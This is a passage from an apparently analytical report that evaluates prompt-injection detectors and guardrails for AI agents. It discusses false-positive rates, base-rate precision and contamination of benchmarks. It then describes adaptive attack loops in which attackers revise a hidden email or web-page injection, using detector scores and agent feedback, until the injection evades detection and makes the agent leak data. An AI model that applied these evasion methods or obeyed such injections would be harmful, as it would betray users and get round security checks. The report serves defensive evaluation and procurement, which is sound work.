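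The harmless entries are unusual too. They all come from datasets whose creators had labelled them malicious, and Li and colleagues overruled those labels. These are therefore borderline cases, so a false-positive rate of 10 percent on them is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary mail. The maker of one product also decided which borderline entries would count as errors for all four. Even scrupulous reviewers would probably label entries using the same idea of harm that they had built into their product.

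### Comparing products at the same false-positive rate

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, argue that recall, the share of attacks a detector catches, can be compared only at equal false-positive rates, because a detector can catch more attacks by flagging more text. They tested their own detector, Gate, on 12,111 examples from 16 public datasets. It caught 95.4 percent of attacks with false positives held to 1 percent, and 98.9 percent with false positives at 4.2 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. Goehausen and Sousa prefer the 1 percent limit because operators report that people start to ignore or bypass a detector that raises more false alarms than that.

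The threshold can matter far more than this. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, the open-source tool its developers no longer maintain, on a set built around harmless text that is hard to tell from attacks. LLM Guard caught none of the attacks when false positives were limited to 1 percent, and 0.3 percent of them when the limit was 5 percent.

Buyers can seldom make such comparisons themselves. When Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for other detectors, the false-positive rate was the figure they found least often. Most results were for recall or F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

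F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Where a competitor's false-positive rate was available, Goehausen and Sousa adjusted Gate's threshold to give it the same rate. On one set of direct injections, with both products at a false-positive rate of 0.7 percent, Gate had an F1 score of 88.7 percent and Lakera Guard had 82.3 percent.

Matching the rates removes one source of bias, but the comparison still favours Gate. Its makers trained it on other examples from the same datasets, and they took Lakera's scores from earlier papers instead of running the current product. They also chose the matching threshold on the same examples they used for scoring, which they acknowledge slightly inflates Gate's result. The average also includes some weaker results. With one threshold for all datasets, Gate had an F1 of 99 percent on a set of attempts to hijack a model's goal, but only 80.2 percent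 on a small set of indirect injections, the type in the supplier's email.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Lakera has advertised a false-positive rate as low as 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Goehausen and Sousa traced this figure to Lakera's internal benchmark, with the detector tuned for each customer. When other researchers tested Lakera Guard on NotInject, a public set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, it flagged 12.4 percent of them. Both figures can be correct, because the tests used different harmless text and perhaps different versions of the product.

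A few suspicious words can make a guardrail more likely to flag a prompt. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guardrail model Granite flagged 1.77 percent of the NotInject prompts with one such word and 10.62 percent of those with three. These percentages represent only 2 and 12 prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured false alarms with 1,472 harmless prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing ones about subjects such as security or system prompts, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. Their best detector, a version of the small DeBERTa model that they trained, had an F1 of almost 99 percent on an ordinary test but flagged 31 percent of the public prompts and 48 percent of the written ones. A simpler detector rated a request for help with a hijack-resistant system prompt as 85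 percent likely to be an attack. A product with that fault would hinder staff who are trying to secure the company's agents.

Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector gave nearly a third of the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Shire and Kim found no threshold for any of the three detectors they trained that kept F1 at 95 percent or more while flagging at most 10 percent of the public prompts.

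They then added 419 harmless prompts in the style of their written set to the training data. False positives on the written prompts fell from 48 percent to 0.1 percent, but hardly changed on the public prompts, at 31 percent. If a vendor made the same mistake by training on harmless examples that resemble a benchmark, its published false-positive rate would fall sharply, but its customers would notice little difference.

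Shire and Kim also tested detectors from other developers. Protect AI's detector flagged 22 percent of all the harmless prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15 percent, but it caught only 37 percent of the attacks in the main test. A simple list of keyword rules flagged 23 percent of the harmless prompts and caught under 4 percent of the attacks.

Most companies should see lower rates than these, because Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts. But the subject of a text can affect the rate even when it has nothing to do with AI. One of their detectors flagged 25 percent of harmless legal texts and no harmless medical texts, so a law firm and a hospital could get very different false alarm rates from the same product.

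### When the test overlaps with the training data

A detector may also score well because some of the test prompts were in its training data. Oblakov and colleagues disclose this problem for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, their guardrail for Russian and English. It caught 99.9 percent of the attacks in a Russian test set that overlaps with its training data by at least 27.1 percent. Memorising the shared prompts can't fully explain the score, because the detector also caught nearly all the other attacks, but those may closely resemble its training examples.

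Vendors can't rule out overlap just by keeping a benchmark out of their own training data. Many build their detectors on general language models, and Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that those models had already been trained on the popular public collections of injections.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models on prompts from public benchmarks and on newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's score fell from 91.0 percent on the benchmark prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones, while the most consistent model's score fell by about 6.5 points. The paper suggests that such drops may occur because the training data included benchmark prompts, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

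### Injections from live websites

BrowseSafe++ is a more realistic test than most because 32,187 of its 38,675 pairs of web pages contain injections that Chen and colleagues found on live websites. The other 6,488 pairs come from an earlier collection. For privacy, Chen and colleagues replaced names, brands and other identifying details on each page with fictional ones, but left the injections unchanged. They used BrowseSafe++ to train BrowseSafe-Guard, keeping 9,175 pairs for testing.

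The pairing means the recall and the false-positive rate come from the same kinds of page. Chen and colleagues also recorded when each live injection appeared. In 2026 they found 133 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal that they hadn't seen in 2025, so a test set frozen at the end of 2025 would contain none of them.

Sixteen general or specialised models received the same written policy, which told them to treat a page as safe unless it showed clear malicious intent. GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 of the 16, at 91.30 to 91.55 percent depending on the page format. It caught 96 to 97 percent of the attacks but flagged 13.82 to 15.10 percent of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only about 4 percent of harmless pages but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks. Its figures leave out the 4 to 5 percent of pages for which it gave no valid answer, usually because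 it refused.

BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 1.35 percent of harmless pages in HTML, 5.77 percent as accessibility trees and 7.40 percent in Markdown. Chen and colleagues don't list its recall, but it follows from the accuracy they report. Half the pages in the test contain an attack, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that the detector lets through. This gives:

recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate

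Recall is 93.8 percent for Markdown (2 × 0.9321 − 1 + 0.0740) and just under 98 percent for HTML (2 × 0.9830 − 1 + 0.0135).

These figures also involve a conflict of interest, since Perplexity helped build both the test and the detector that scored highest on it. Recall is probably lower for attacks in general, because existing filters had already selected the live pages.

### Why most alarms are false

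Half of the test pages contain an attack, but attacks are much rarer in normal use. Let *N* be the number of pages an agent reads, *π* the share that contain an injection, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Then:

number of alarms = *N* × [*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*]

precision = *πR* / [*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*]

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 pages and 1 in 1,000 carries an injection, so 100 pages are attacks and 99,900 are harmless. On Markdown, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 94 of the attacks (0.938 × 100) and flag about 7,390 harmless pages (0.074 × 99,900). Of its roughly 7,490 alarms, only about 1 in 80 would be real.

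On HTML, the detector would catch about 98 attacks and flag about 1,350 harmless pages (0.0135 × 99,900), so roughly 1 alarm in 15 would be real. Its F1 would fall from 98 percent on the balanced test to about 13 percent, even though its error rates would be the same.

The same calculation for other detectors and thresholds gives:

| Detector and page format | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
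|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 98.0% | 1.35% | 98 | 1,349 | 6.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | 93.8% | 7.40% | 94 | 7,393 | 1.3% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown, stricter threshold | 83.5% | 0.88% | 84 | 879 | 8.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Markdown | 96.7% | 15.10% | 97 | 15,085 | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Markdown | about 77% | 3.77% | 77 | 3,766 | 2.0% |

The stricter threshold misses ten more attacks but avoids more than 6,500 false alarms. Many companies would probably accept the additional missed attacks if someone had to investigate each alarm.

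The attack rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will vary between a public inbox and a folder of internal documents. Shire and Kim calculated that their DeBERTa detector's precision would fall from 89 percent to 7 percent if attacks went from 1 in 10 inputs to 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, a detector with BrowseSafe-Guard's recall on Markdown would need a false-positive rate just under 0.1 percent for half its alarms to be real. This is about the lowest rate Lakera advertises, and well below the 0.88 percent BrowseSafe-Guard reached on Markdown with its stricter threshold.

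Perplexity's experience suggests that this problem also occurs in practice. In about a year, the classifier on its browser agent flagged roughly 603,000 pages. Chen and colleagues pooled these with pages that matched their search patterns, removed duplicates and had three large models check the rest. The models judged that only 58,036 pages contained an injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been right. The models may have rejected some real attacks, and Perplexity may have set the classifier to flag even doubtful pages, but most of the alarms were probably false.

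### What blocking costs

False alarms burden the security team when the product only logs them, and the person using the agent when it blocks the content. Suppose the mail assistant reads 100 outside emails a day. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the product would withhold about one harmless email a day, and the employee might not notice that it was missing from her inbox summary.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pages an agent reads for a task. If errors are independent, a 20-page task has a 24 percent chance of at least one false alarm at BrowseSafe-Guard's HTML rate and a 79 percent chance at its Markdown rate.

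Chen and colleagues measured the effect of false alarms by placing BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector checked each page in Markdown before the agent could read it. On clean pages, the agent completed 97.85 percent of 1,024 tasks without the detector and 91.21 percent with it. On pages containing the original injections, the detector reduced the attack success rate on the first try from 4.00 to 1.37 percent.

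If 1 page in 1,000 carries an injection, these results imply that in 100,000 tasks of one page each, the detector would prevent two or three successful attacks and cause about 6,600 ordinary tasks to fail, or roughly 2,500 failed tasks for each attack prevented. If each failure took up two minutes of an employee's time, preventing one attack would take about 84 hours of staff time. That might be worthwhile for an agent that can send out confidential price lists, but it would not be for one that only looks up train times.

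A company can make false alarms less disruptive by choosing a milder response. For example, the product could let the assistant summarise a flagged email but require the employee's approval before it sends anything. A false alarm would then usually not interrupt her work, because most summaries don't involve sending a message. The approval step wouldn't protect her from a misleading summary, though, such as one with false bank details.

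### Why vendors struggle to count their own errors

Vendors could choose better thresholds if they knew how often their products were wrong on customers' real traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, three employees of Microsoft, which sells guardrails, explain why this is hard to measure (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026). Contracts and privacy guarantees can prohibit a provider's staff from reading what customers send, and some prohibit even an AI model from reading it for evaluation. The provider then knows what the guardrail decided, but not whether the decision was right.

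Missed attacks are hard to count even for a company that can read all its own traffic. In the Markdown example, BrowseSafe-Guard leaves about 92,500 pages unflagged, and about six of them contain an injection. A reviewer would have to read about 15,000 of them, on average, to find one. False alarms are easier to find because a reviewer can check the flagged pages, and employees complain when a product blocks their work but not when an attack ends in an ordinary-looking summary. A company could therefore conclude that its detector flags too many pages and misses almost nothing.

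CorrectGuard uses a second model to estimate whether each of a guardrail's decisions is correct. The second model learns from public examples with known answers, so nobody has to read the customer's text. Faulkner and colleagues tested the idea on 13 datasets, using three open-weight guardrails as substitutes for commercial ones. They held out each dataset in turn to imitate unfamiliar traffic.

The guardrails averaged 58 to 69 percent accuracy on these datasets. The best second model for each guardrail, always a version of GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples, was right about the guardrail's decisions 79 to 84 percent of the time. But with the weakest guardrail, the method brought no improvement on the two datasets closest to the mail assistant's work, one of email attacks and one of ordinary harmless requests.

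Some of the other second models gave a probability that each decision was right. Even the best of these probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average, too much for a reliable estimate of a guardrail's overall accuracy. They were more useful for ranking decisions. With the best ranking for each guardrail, a provider could accept 24 to 36 percent of the decisions, with at most a tenth of those accepted being wrong, and send the rest to a stronger check.

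Results were worse under the strictest privacy rules, where the second model received only a scrambled fingerprint of the text. At the same error limit, a provider could accept 14 percent of one guardrail's decisions and less than 2 percent of the others'. Vendors whose customers require these rules will probably have to keep basing their published figures on test sets.

### What high recall on common attacks is worth

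A detector with many false alarms can still provide useful protection. Most injections in BrowseSafe++ use explicit wording, and an attacker who leaves such text on a public page may never tailor it to a particular company. At its recall rates on the test, BrowseSafe-Guard would let about one in sixteen of these pages reach an agent in Markdown and about one in fifty in HTML.

A guardrail may reduce harm by a smaller percentage than the share of attacks it blocks. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5 percent of the pages with original injections, but successful attacks on the Gemini agent fell by two-thirds, from 41 to 14 in 1,024 tasks. The injections it missed may have been better than average at misleading the agent. Blocking a page can also disrupt the user's task, which is all some attackers want. A two-thirds reduction would still be well worth having for a company whose agents read thousands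 of attacked pages.

A correct alarm can also protect more than one person. If the detector flags the supplier's email in one mailbox, the security team can block the sender and search the other mailboxes for the same text. The team can then find copies that a detector with 80 percent recall per email missed.

A second check can remove some of the false alarms. Gate resolves about 90 percent of requests in its first stage and sends the rest for further analysis. The median request takes 53 milliseconds, while the slowest 5 percent take more than half a second. If a company sent the roughly 7,490 alarms from the Markdown example to GPT-6 Astra, and the two models' errors were independent, about 1,200 alarms would remain, including 91 of the 94 real ones. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because both models may flag the same harmless pages.

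Despite its criticism of guardrails, Mindgard still considers them a valuable layer of defence. It advises companies to test them against their own models, tools and data, and to repeat the tests as attacks change. The false-positive rate is easier to measure than recall. A company can run the product in log-only mode on its own mail for a few weeks, as Uber does before it turns on blocking, and have someone read the flagged messages. To estimate recall at the same threshold, the company needs attacks that the vendor has never seen.

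## What happens when attackers adapt

Even attacks that the vendor has never seen are a fixed test set if the company tries each one once and moves on. Someone who wants the price list can send a second email when the first one fails. According to Nasr and colleagues, most adaptive attacks follow the same loop. Against the mail assistant it would run like this:

1. The attacker, or a language model working for them, proposes several versions of the hidden paragraph.
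2. They test each version on the assistant, or on a copy of it.
3. They score each version by how close it came to getting the price list sent.
4. They revise the best versions and test again.

Whether an adapted attack succeeds depends on what the attacker can see. A detector's numerical score is especially useful, because it shows whether a change helped even when the detector blocked both versions. If attackers learn only whether the whole attack worked, nearly all their early tries look equally bad. Nasr and colleagues say this makes an automated search close to random guessing.

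The measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what the tester counts as success. Some tests count an attack as successful once it gets past the detector. Others also require the agent to follow the injected instructions, which is harder to achieve because changes that make the text look harmless to the detector may also make the agent ignore it.

### Four detectors against automated search and human attackers

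In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences. The attacks had a success rate above 90 percent against most of them, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Some of the defences are special prompts or extra training for the model. Four are detectors: Protect AI's, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial product, Model Armor.

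The team tested the detectors on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for agents that handle email, chat and travel bookings. One language model proposed attacks and another graded them, with up to 800 tries per scenario. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries when successful, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
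|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

The adaptive search succeeded against the unprotected GPT-5 Mini in three-quarters of the scenarios, while the fixed attack never worked on that model, with or without a detector. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection.

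PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74 to 39 percent. Prompt Guard disrupted little work and stopped few attacks. Model Armor made little difference to Gemini but cut the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 56 percent, so the same product can protect one model better than another. The team left out some scenarios when testing Protect AI's detector, so its 81 percent attack success rate doesn't mean that the detector made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack.

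The automated attacker received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. This is realistic for Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard, because anyone can download them and read the scores. Model Armor is proprietary, so an attacker would need their own access to it and have to guess the victim's settings. The automated attacker also saw how the agent responded to each attempt. The sender of the supplier's email would normally see neither the agent's response nor the output of the victim's detector.

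The scores were not essential. The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents through a web page. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell entrants that a defence might be present. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

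Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which is far more than an attacker would learn from the supplier's email. Treating hundreds of people as a single attacker also exaggerates what one criminal could do, though it is a fairer measure for a shop's chatbot or a public mailbox, which that many people may well attack.

### Microsoft's detector in a simulated mail assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that was much closer to the attack on the mail assistant. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant. A submission succeeded if the assistant read the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant then sent a specified message to a specified address. Microsoft employees were among the main organisers, and Microsoft's Prompt Shields was one of the defences.

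Entrants knew which defence they faced. After each try they learned whether the detector had flagged the email, whether the assistant had called its mail tool, and whether the recipient and message were correct. They never saw a detector's score or the assistant's answer.

Besides Prompt Shields, the organisers tested a large model as a judge and TaskTracker, a research detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs that an email has changed the model's task. They also tested "spotlighting", which marks the emails' text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. In one level, which closely resembled the theft of the price list, entrants had to make the assistant find a confidential profit forecast in another email and send it out. The second column below gives results for that level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third column averages over all levels in the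 first phase, and the last comes from 1,000 real office emails.

| Defence | Share of teams that succeeded | Average submissions before a team's first success | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0% to 5.7% |
| Large model as judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All defences together | 17% | not reported | 10.0% |

The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and results varied enormously between teams. Still, attackers clearly had to work harder against the judge than against Prompt Shields. This may be partly because of the threshold set for Prompt Shields. It flagged none of the 1,000 office emails, so the organisers could perhaps have set it to catch more attacks while accepting some false alarms.

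Fewer than 1 percent of the first phase's 370,724 submissions succeeded. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate, but it is a poor guide to whether a patient attacker will succeed, since most teams that tried to steal the forecast with Prompt Shields in place eventually did.

Attackers seemed to face a trade-off between getting past a detector and getting the assistant to act. The assistant called its mail tool for about 19 percent of the emails that detectors flagged and 4 percent of those they didn't. The real trade-off is probably weaker than this suggests, because entrants also sent harmless emails to probe the defences, and the unflagged group includes emails from levels with no detector.

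For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and invited people to attack again. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors on every email that had triggered the mail tool. The updated Prompt Shields caught 68 percent of those from the first phase, compared with 60 percent for the old version, but only 49 percent of those from the second phase, when entrants had moved on to new attacks. The judge's recall fell much less between phases, from 99.4 to 96.5 percent.

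Nobody in the second phase defeated all the defences together when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. This is the best result for detectors in any of these studies. It seems to conflict with the claim by Nasr and colleagues that their attacks also beat combinations of guardrails, though they give no separate figures for those combinations. The second phase lasted only five weeks, and entrants spread 90,916 submissions over 24 combinations of level, model and defence, so a longer contest might have produced a success. Abdelnabi and colleagues also acknowledge that flagging one harmless email in ten would be too much for most companies.

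### How success grows with the number of tries

Chen and colleagues studied newer models with BrowseSafe-Adapt, an automated attacker that starts from an injection in their BrowseSafe++ collection of web pages. If the original injection fails, one model reviews what the agent did and others revise it. The attacker gets up to 64 tries, counting the original, on each of 1,024 tasks. It can change the injection but not the user's request or the rest of the page.

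The table shows the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the adaptive results by whether the attacker wanted to change something in the agent's workspace, such as a file or message, or only the agent's answer.

| Agent's model | Original injection | Up to 64 tries | Change in workspace | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
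| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The original injections would have given a misleading ranking. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 looked equally safe on the first try, and both looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant after 64 tries.

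Against every model, workspace changes were harder to achieve than changes to the answer. For the mail assistant, sending the price list is a workspace change, while reporting false bank details changes only the answer. If the pattern carries over to email, a company using Claude Sonnet 5 has more reason to worry about the bank details than about the price list.

The attacker in this test received generous feedback. After every failure, it could study the agent's answer and tool calls, along with a list of the conditions it had not yet met. Someone with a private copy of the agent could collect much of the same information.

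Chen and colleagues ran the same attack on the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent with the BrowseSafe-Guard detector in front of it. The detector blocked 94.53 percent of the pages with the original injections, but after 64 tries the attack success rate was still 84.18 percent, compared with 93.55 percent without the detector.

If tries were independent, a success rate of 93.55 percent after 64 tries would mean a chance per try, *p*, of about 4.2 percent, since 1 − (1 − *p*)^64 = 0.9355. A detector that blocked 94.53 percent of tries at random would reduce that chance to about 0.23 percent (4.2 percent × 0.0547), and the attacker would succeed on only about 14 percent of tasks after 64 tries. The observed rate was surprisingly high, at six times that figure.

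Adaptation doesn't account for the whole difference, because the detector never blocked at random. As the first-try results showed, the injections that it missed were better than average at misleading the agent, so success on the first try fell only from 4.00 to 1.37 percent. Repeating a 1.37 percent chance 64 times gives 59 percent. The effect of adaptation is clearest if the same calculation starts from the measured first-try rates and stops at eight tries:

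| Tries | No detector, expected without adaptation | No detector, observed | With detector, expected without adaptation | With detector, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.00% | 1.4% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 27.9% | 78.91% | 10.4% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 92.7% | 93.55% | 58.6% | 84.18% |

With the detector in place, an attacker with eight tries succeeded about six times as often as repetition alone would predict. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain this, because they would lower the success rate below the prediction. The attacker would succeed on the easy tasks early and be left with the hard ones.

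The detector did slow the attacker down. The average number of tries rose from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each failed search as 64 tries. For attacks that changed the workspace, the success rate after 64 tries fell from 82.13 to 66.67 percent, a larger drop than for attacks overall. But users would seldom have noticed the attacks that succeeded, because the protected agent also completed the user's own task in 182 of the 194 successful workspace attacks.

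Other studies also show that limiting an attacker's tries can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66 percent at the full budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker for hundreds of rounds and found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all the planted secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer.

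Comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks can also exaggerate the difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the strongest attack's average success rate against several defences on a small model rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the increase probably comes from that choice.

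### When evading the detector weakens the attack

Attacks lose some of their effectiveness when attackers reword them to evade detection, and Biswas (2026) measured this loss in *Confidently Wrong*. For each of 91 injections, he had a language model write four paraphrases and kept the one that the detector scored as least suspicious. He did this separately for the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and for Protect AI's detector, then ran the chosen paraphrases on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to see whether they still worked.

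| | Prompt Guard 2 | Protect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the detector, original text | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Missed by the detector, paraphrase | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Worked on the model, original text | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Worked on the model, paraphrase | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Missed and worked, paraphrase | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Judged by evasion alone, Prompt Guard 2 looks almost useless after four paraphrases, but the paraphrases were also much less likely to make the model act. Paraphrasing may even have left the attacker worse off. In a larger set of about 210 unmodified injections, 23 percent got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same model, and 29 percent got past Protect AI's detector and worked. The comparison is rough because the two sets aren't identical, but it gives no sign that paraphrasing helped the attacker overall.

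Biswas calls his figures a lower bound, because a stronger rewriter or more tries would raise them. The more important limit is that his rewriter received feedback only from the detector, not on whether a paraphrase still worked as an attack. BrowseSafe-Adapt instead chose its revisions based on what the agent did, and 848 of its 862 successes against the protected agent came on pages that passed the detector.

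The attack's success therefore depends largely on whether the attacker can test it on a similar assistant. An attacker who can only download the detector and revise a paragraph until it passes may produce an email that reaches the assistant but has no effect. Running a similar assistant as well would let the attacker discard those versions before sending anything. Qwen2.5-3B is also a very small model, and a more capable one might follow a softened instruction that Qwen ignored.

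In the paper, the detectors usually gave the attacks they missed a score close to zero, well below the threshold. If a company had a person check only borderline emails, that reviewer would not have received most of these attacks. Biswas notes that the low scores were partly inevitable because the thresholds were very low, but the average score of the missed attacks was lower still.

### Limiting tries, hiding scores and raising the cost

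A vendor could fairly object that no real customer would let a stranger test 800 emails on its assistant. Against the agent protected by BrowseSafe-Guard, attackers succeeded on 1.37 percent of tasks with one try and 60.35 percent with eight, so a company is much better protected if it can stop an attacker after the first few tries.

None of these tests included a security team that responded to alerts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless emails, and the team holds all mail from a sender after two flags. If the errors are independent, an ordinary supplier who sends ten emails has only about a 0.4 percent chance of triggering the hold, while an attacker whose early attempts are clumsy would be stopped quickly. Errors often aren't independent, since the same footer could trigger the detector every time. An attacker can also open new accounts. Even so, counting flags by sender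 makes better use of the alerts than judging each email separately.

Limits on repeated attempts work less well when the attack is on a web page. The attacker can change the page at any time, and each visit by an agent is another attempt. Because the visits come from different companies, no single company can count all the failures. A vendor that protects many customers could count them across those customers, if its contracts let it combine their data.

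A company cannot limit how much attackers practice on their own copy of a detector or assistant. They can download an open detector, or buy the same assistant and test attacks on their own mailbox. Practice on a different model can also help. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed unrevised attacks from their contest on models that entrants had never targeted, GPT-4o called the mail tool for 58 percent of them and GPT-5 for about 23 percent. The replay tested only the models, so an attacker would still have to get past whatever detection product the company uses.

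Hiding a detector's scores from attackers deprives them of their most useful feedback, and the customer loses little because its security team can still see the scores. But entrants in the mail contest beat Prompt Shields without seeing its scores, using only pass-or-fail feedback on each step of the attack. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues from Mindgard and Lancaster University evaded six detectors, including Microsoft's, with up to 100 percent success in some cases. They also found that studying a model they could inspect helped them evade ones they couldn't.

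A company might do better to hide the verdict as well. If the assistant silently drops a flagged email, the sender can't tell whether the detector caught it, the model ignored it or the employee never asked for a summary. Most people attacking a company by email probably have this little information, but none of these studies measured how well an attacker does under those conditions. The reported success rates may therefore be too high for a stranger writing to a private mailbox, and more accurate for an attacker who has the same product.

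Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much effort each attempt takes. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and argued that a defence doesn't provide real security if a group of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a researcher who proposes a new defence. But a company may still benefit from a defence that only slows attackers down, because a thief who has to work for a week to steal one price list may choose another victim.

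By that measure, some detectors are much better than others. Teams in the mail contest needed nearly six times as many submissions to beat the judge as to beat Prompt Shields. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of tries by only about 75 percent, which would make little difference to an attacker who automates the attempts. None of these studies gives the cost of a successful attack in money, so a buyer can't compare it with the value of what an agent could leak.

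Repeated attempts also take attackers less effort as models take over the work. In 2025, people still beat the automated search of Nasr and colleagues, but the effort required limited how many companies people could attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker as well as the most resistant target. Anyone who can use such a model for attacks can have it write hundreds of revisions overnight.

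Using several different detectors is a more promising way to make attacks harder, because they don't all make the same mistakes. Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and added text meant to influence a judge model. The judge's miss rate rose from 71 to 81 percent, but Prompt Guard 2's fell from 56 to 4 percent because the added text triggered it. An attacker who faces both has to find wording that gets past both and still manipulates the agent. The mail contest suggests that this is difficult, though using more detectors also produces more false alarms.

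### Which products researchers have tested this way

Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields are the two commercial guardrails with published results in these studies. Researchers tested Model Armor with both automated search and human attackers, and Prompt Shields mainly with human attackers. Both sets of results are more than a year old. In the mail contest, the recall of Prompt Shields rose with an update and fell when entrants wrote new attacks. The results are therefore better evidence about this type of product than about the versions on sale today.

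*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports a small, more recent test of the defences that Google places around its models on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses. The paper's attack on Gemini Flash 3.6 through that service succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries per scenario, while an existing attack program succeeded in 2. Because 25 queries is a modest number, 6 is better read as a minimum than as the product's failure rate.

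The other detectors in these tests are publicly downloadable tools or research models such as BrowseSafe-Guard. Some are related to commercial products. For example, Palo Alto Networks, which sells Prisma AIRS, owns Protect AI. But a result for Protect AI's free detector doesn't show how well Prisma AIRS would perform, because the commercial suite may use other models and checks.

None of these studies reports an adaptive test of Check Point's guardrail (formerly Lakera Guard), F5 AI Guardrails, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Cisco AI Defense, Prisma AIRS or CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian. Lakera created Gandalf, a public game in which players try to extract a secret from a protected model. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that the game involves direct injection and doesn't require the model to misuse a tool. A guardrail's success in the game is therefore weak evidence that it would catch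 instructions hidden in an email.

The missing tests don't show that these products are weak. Some may use better detectors than the ones that failed, and several also check tool calls or restrict what an agent can do, which a test of text detection would not measure. But a vendor that claims its detector resists adaptive attackers should be able to provide how many tries and what feedback the attacker got, the share of attacks that made an agent act, and the false-positive rate at the same threshold. It should also name the agent's model, since Model Armor's result went from 90 to 56 percent when only that model changed.

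## What incidents in deployed products show

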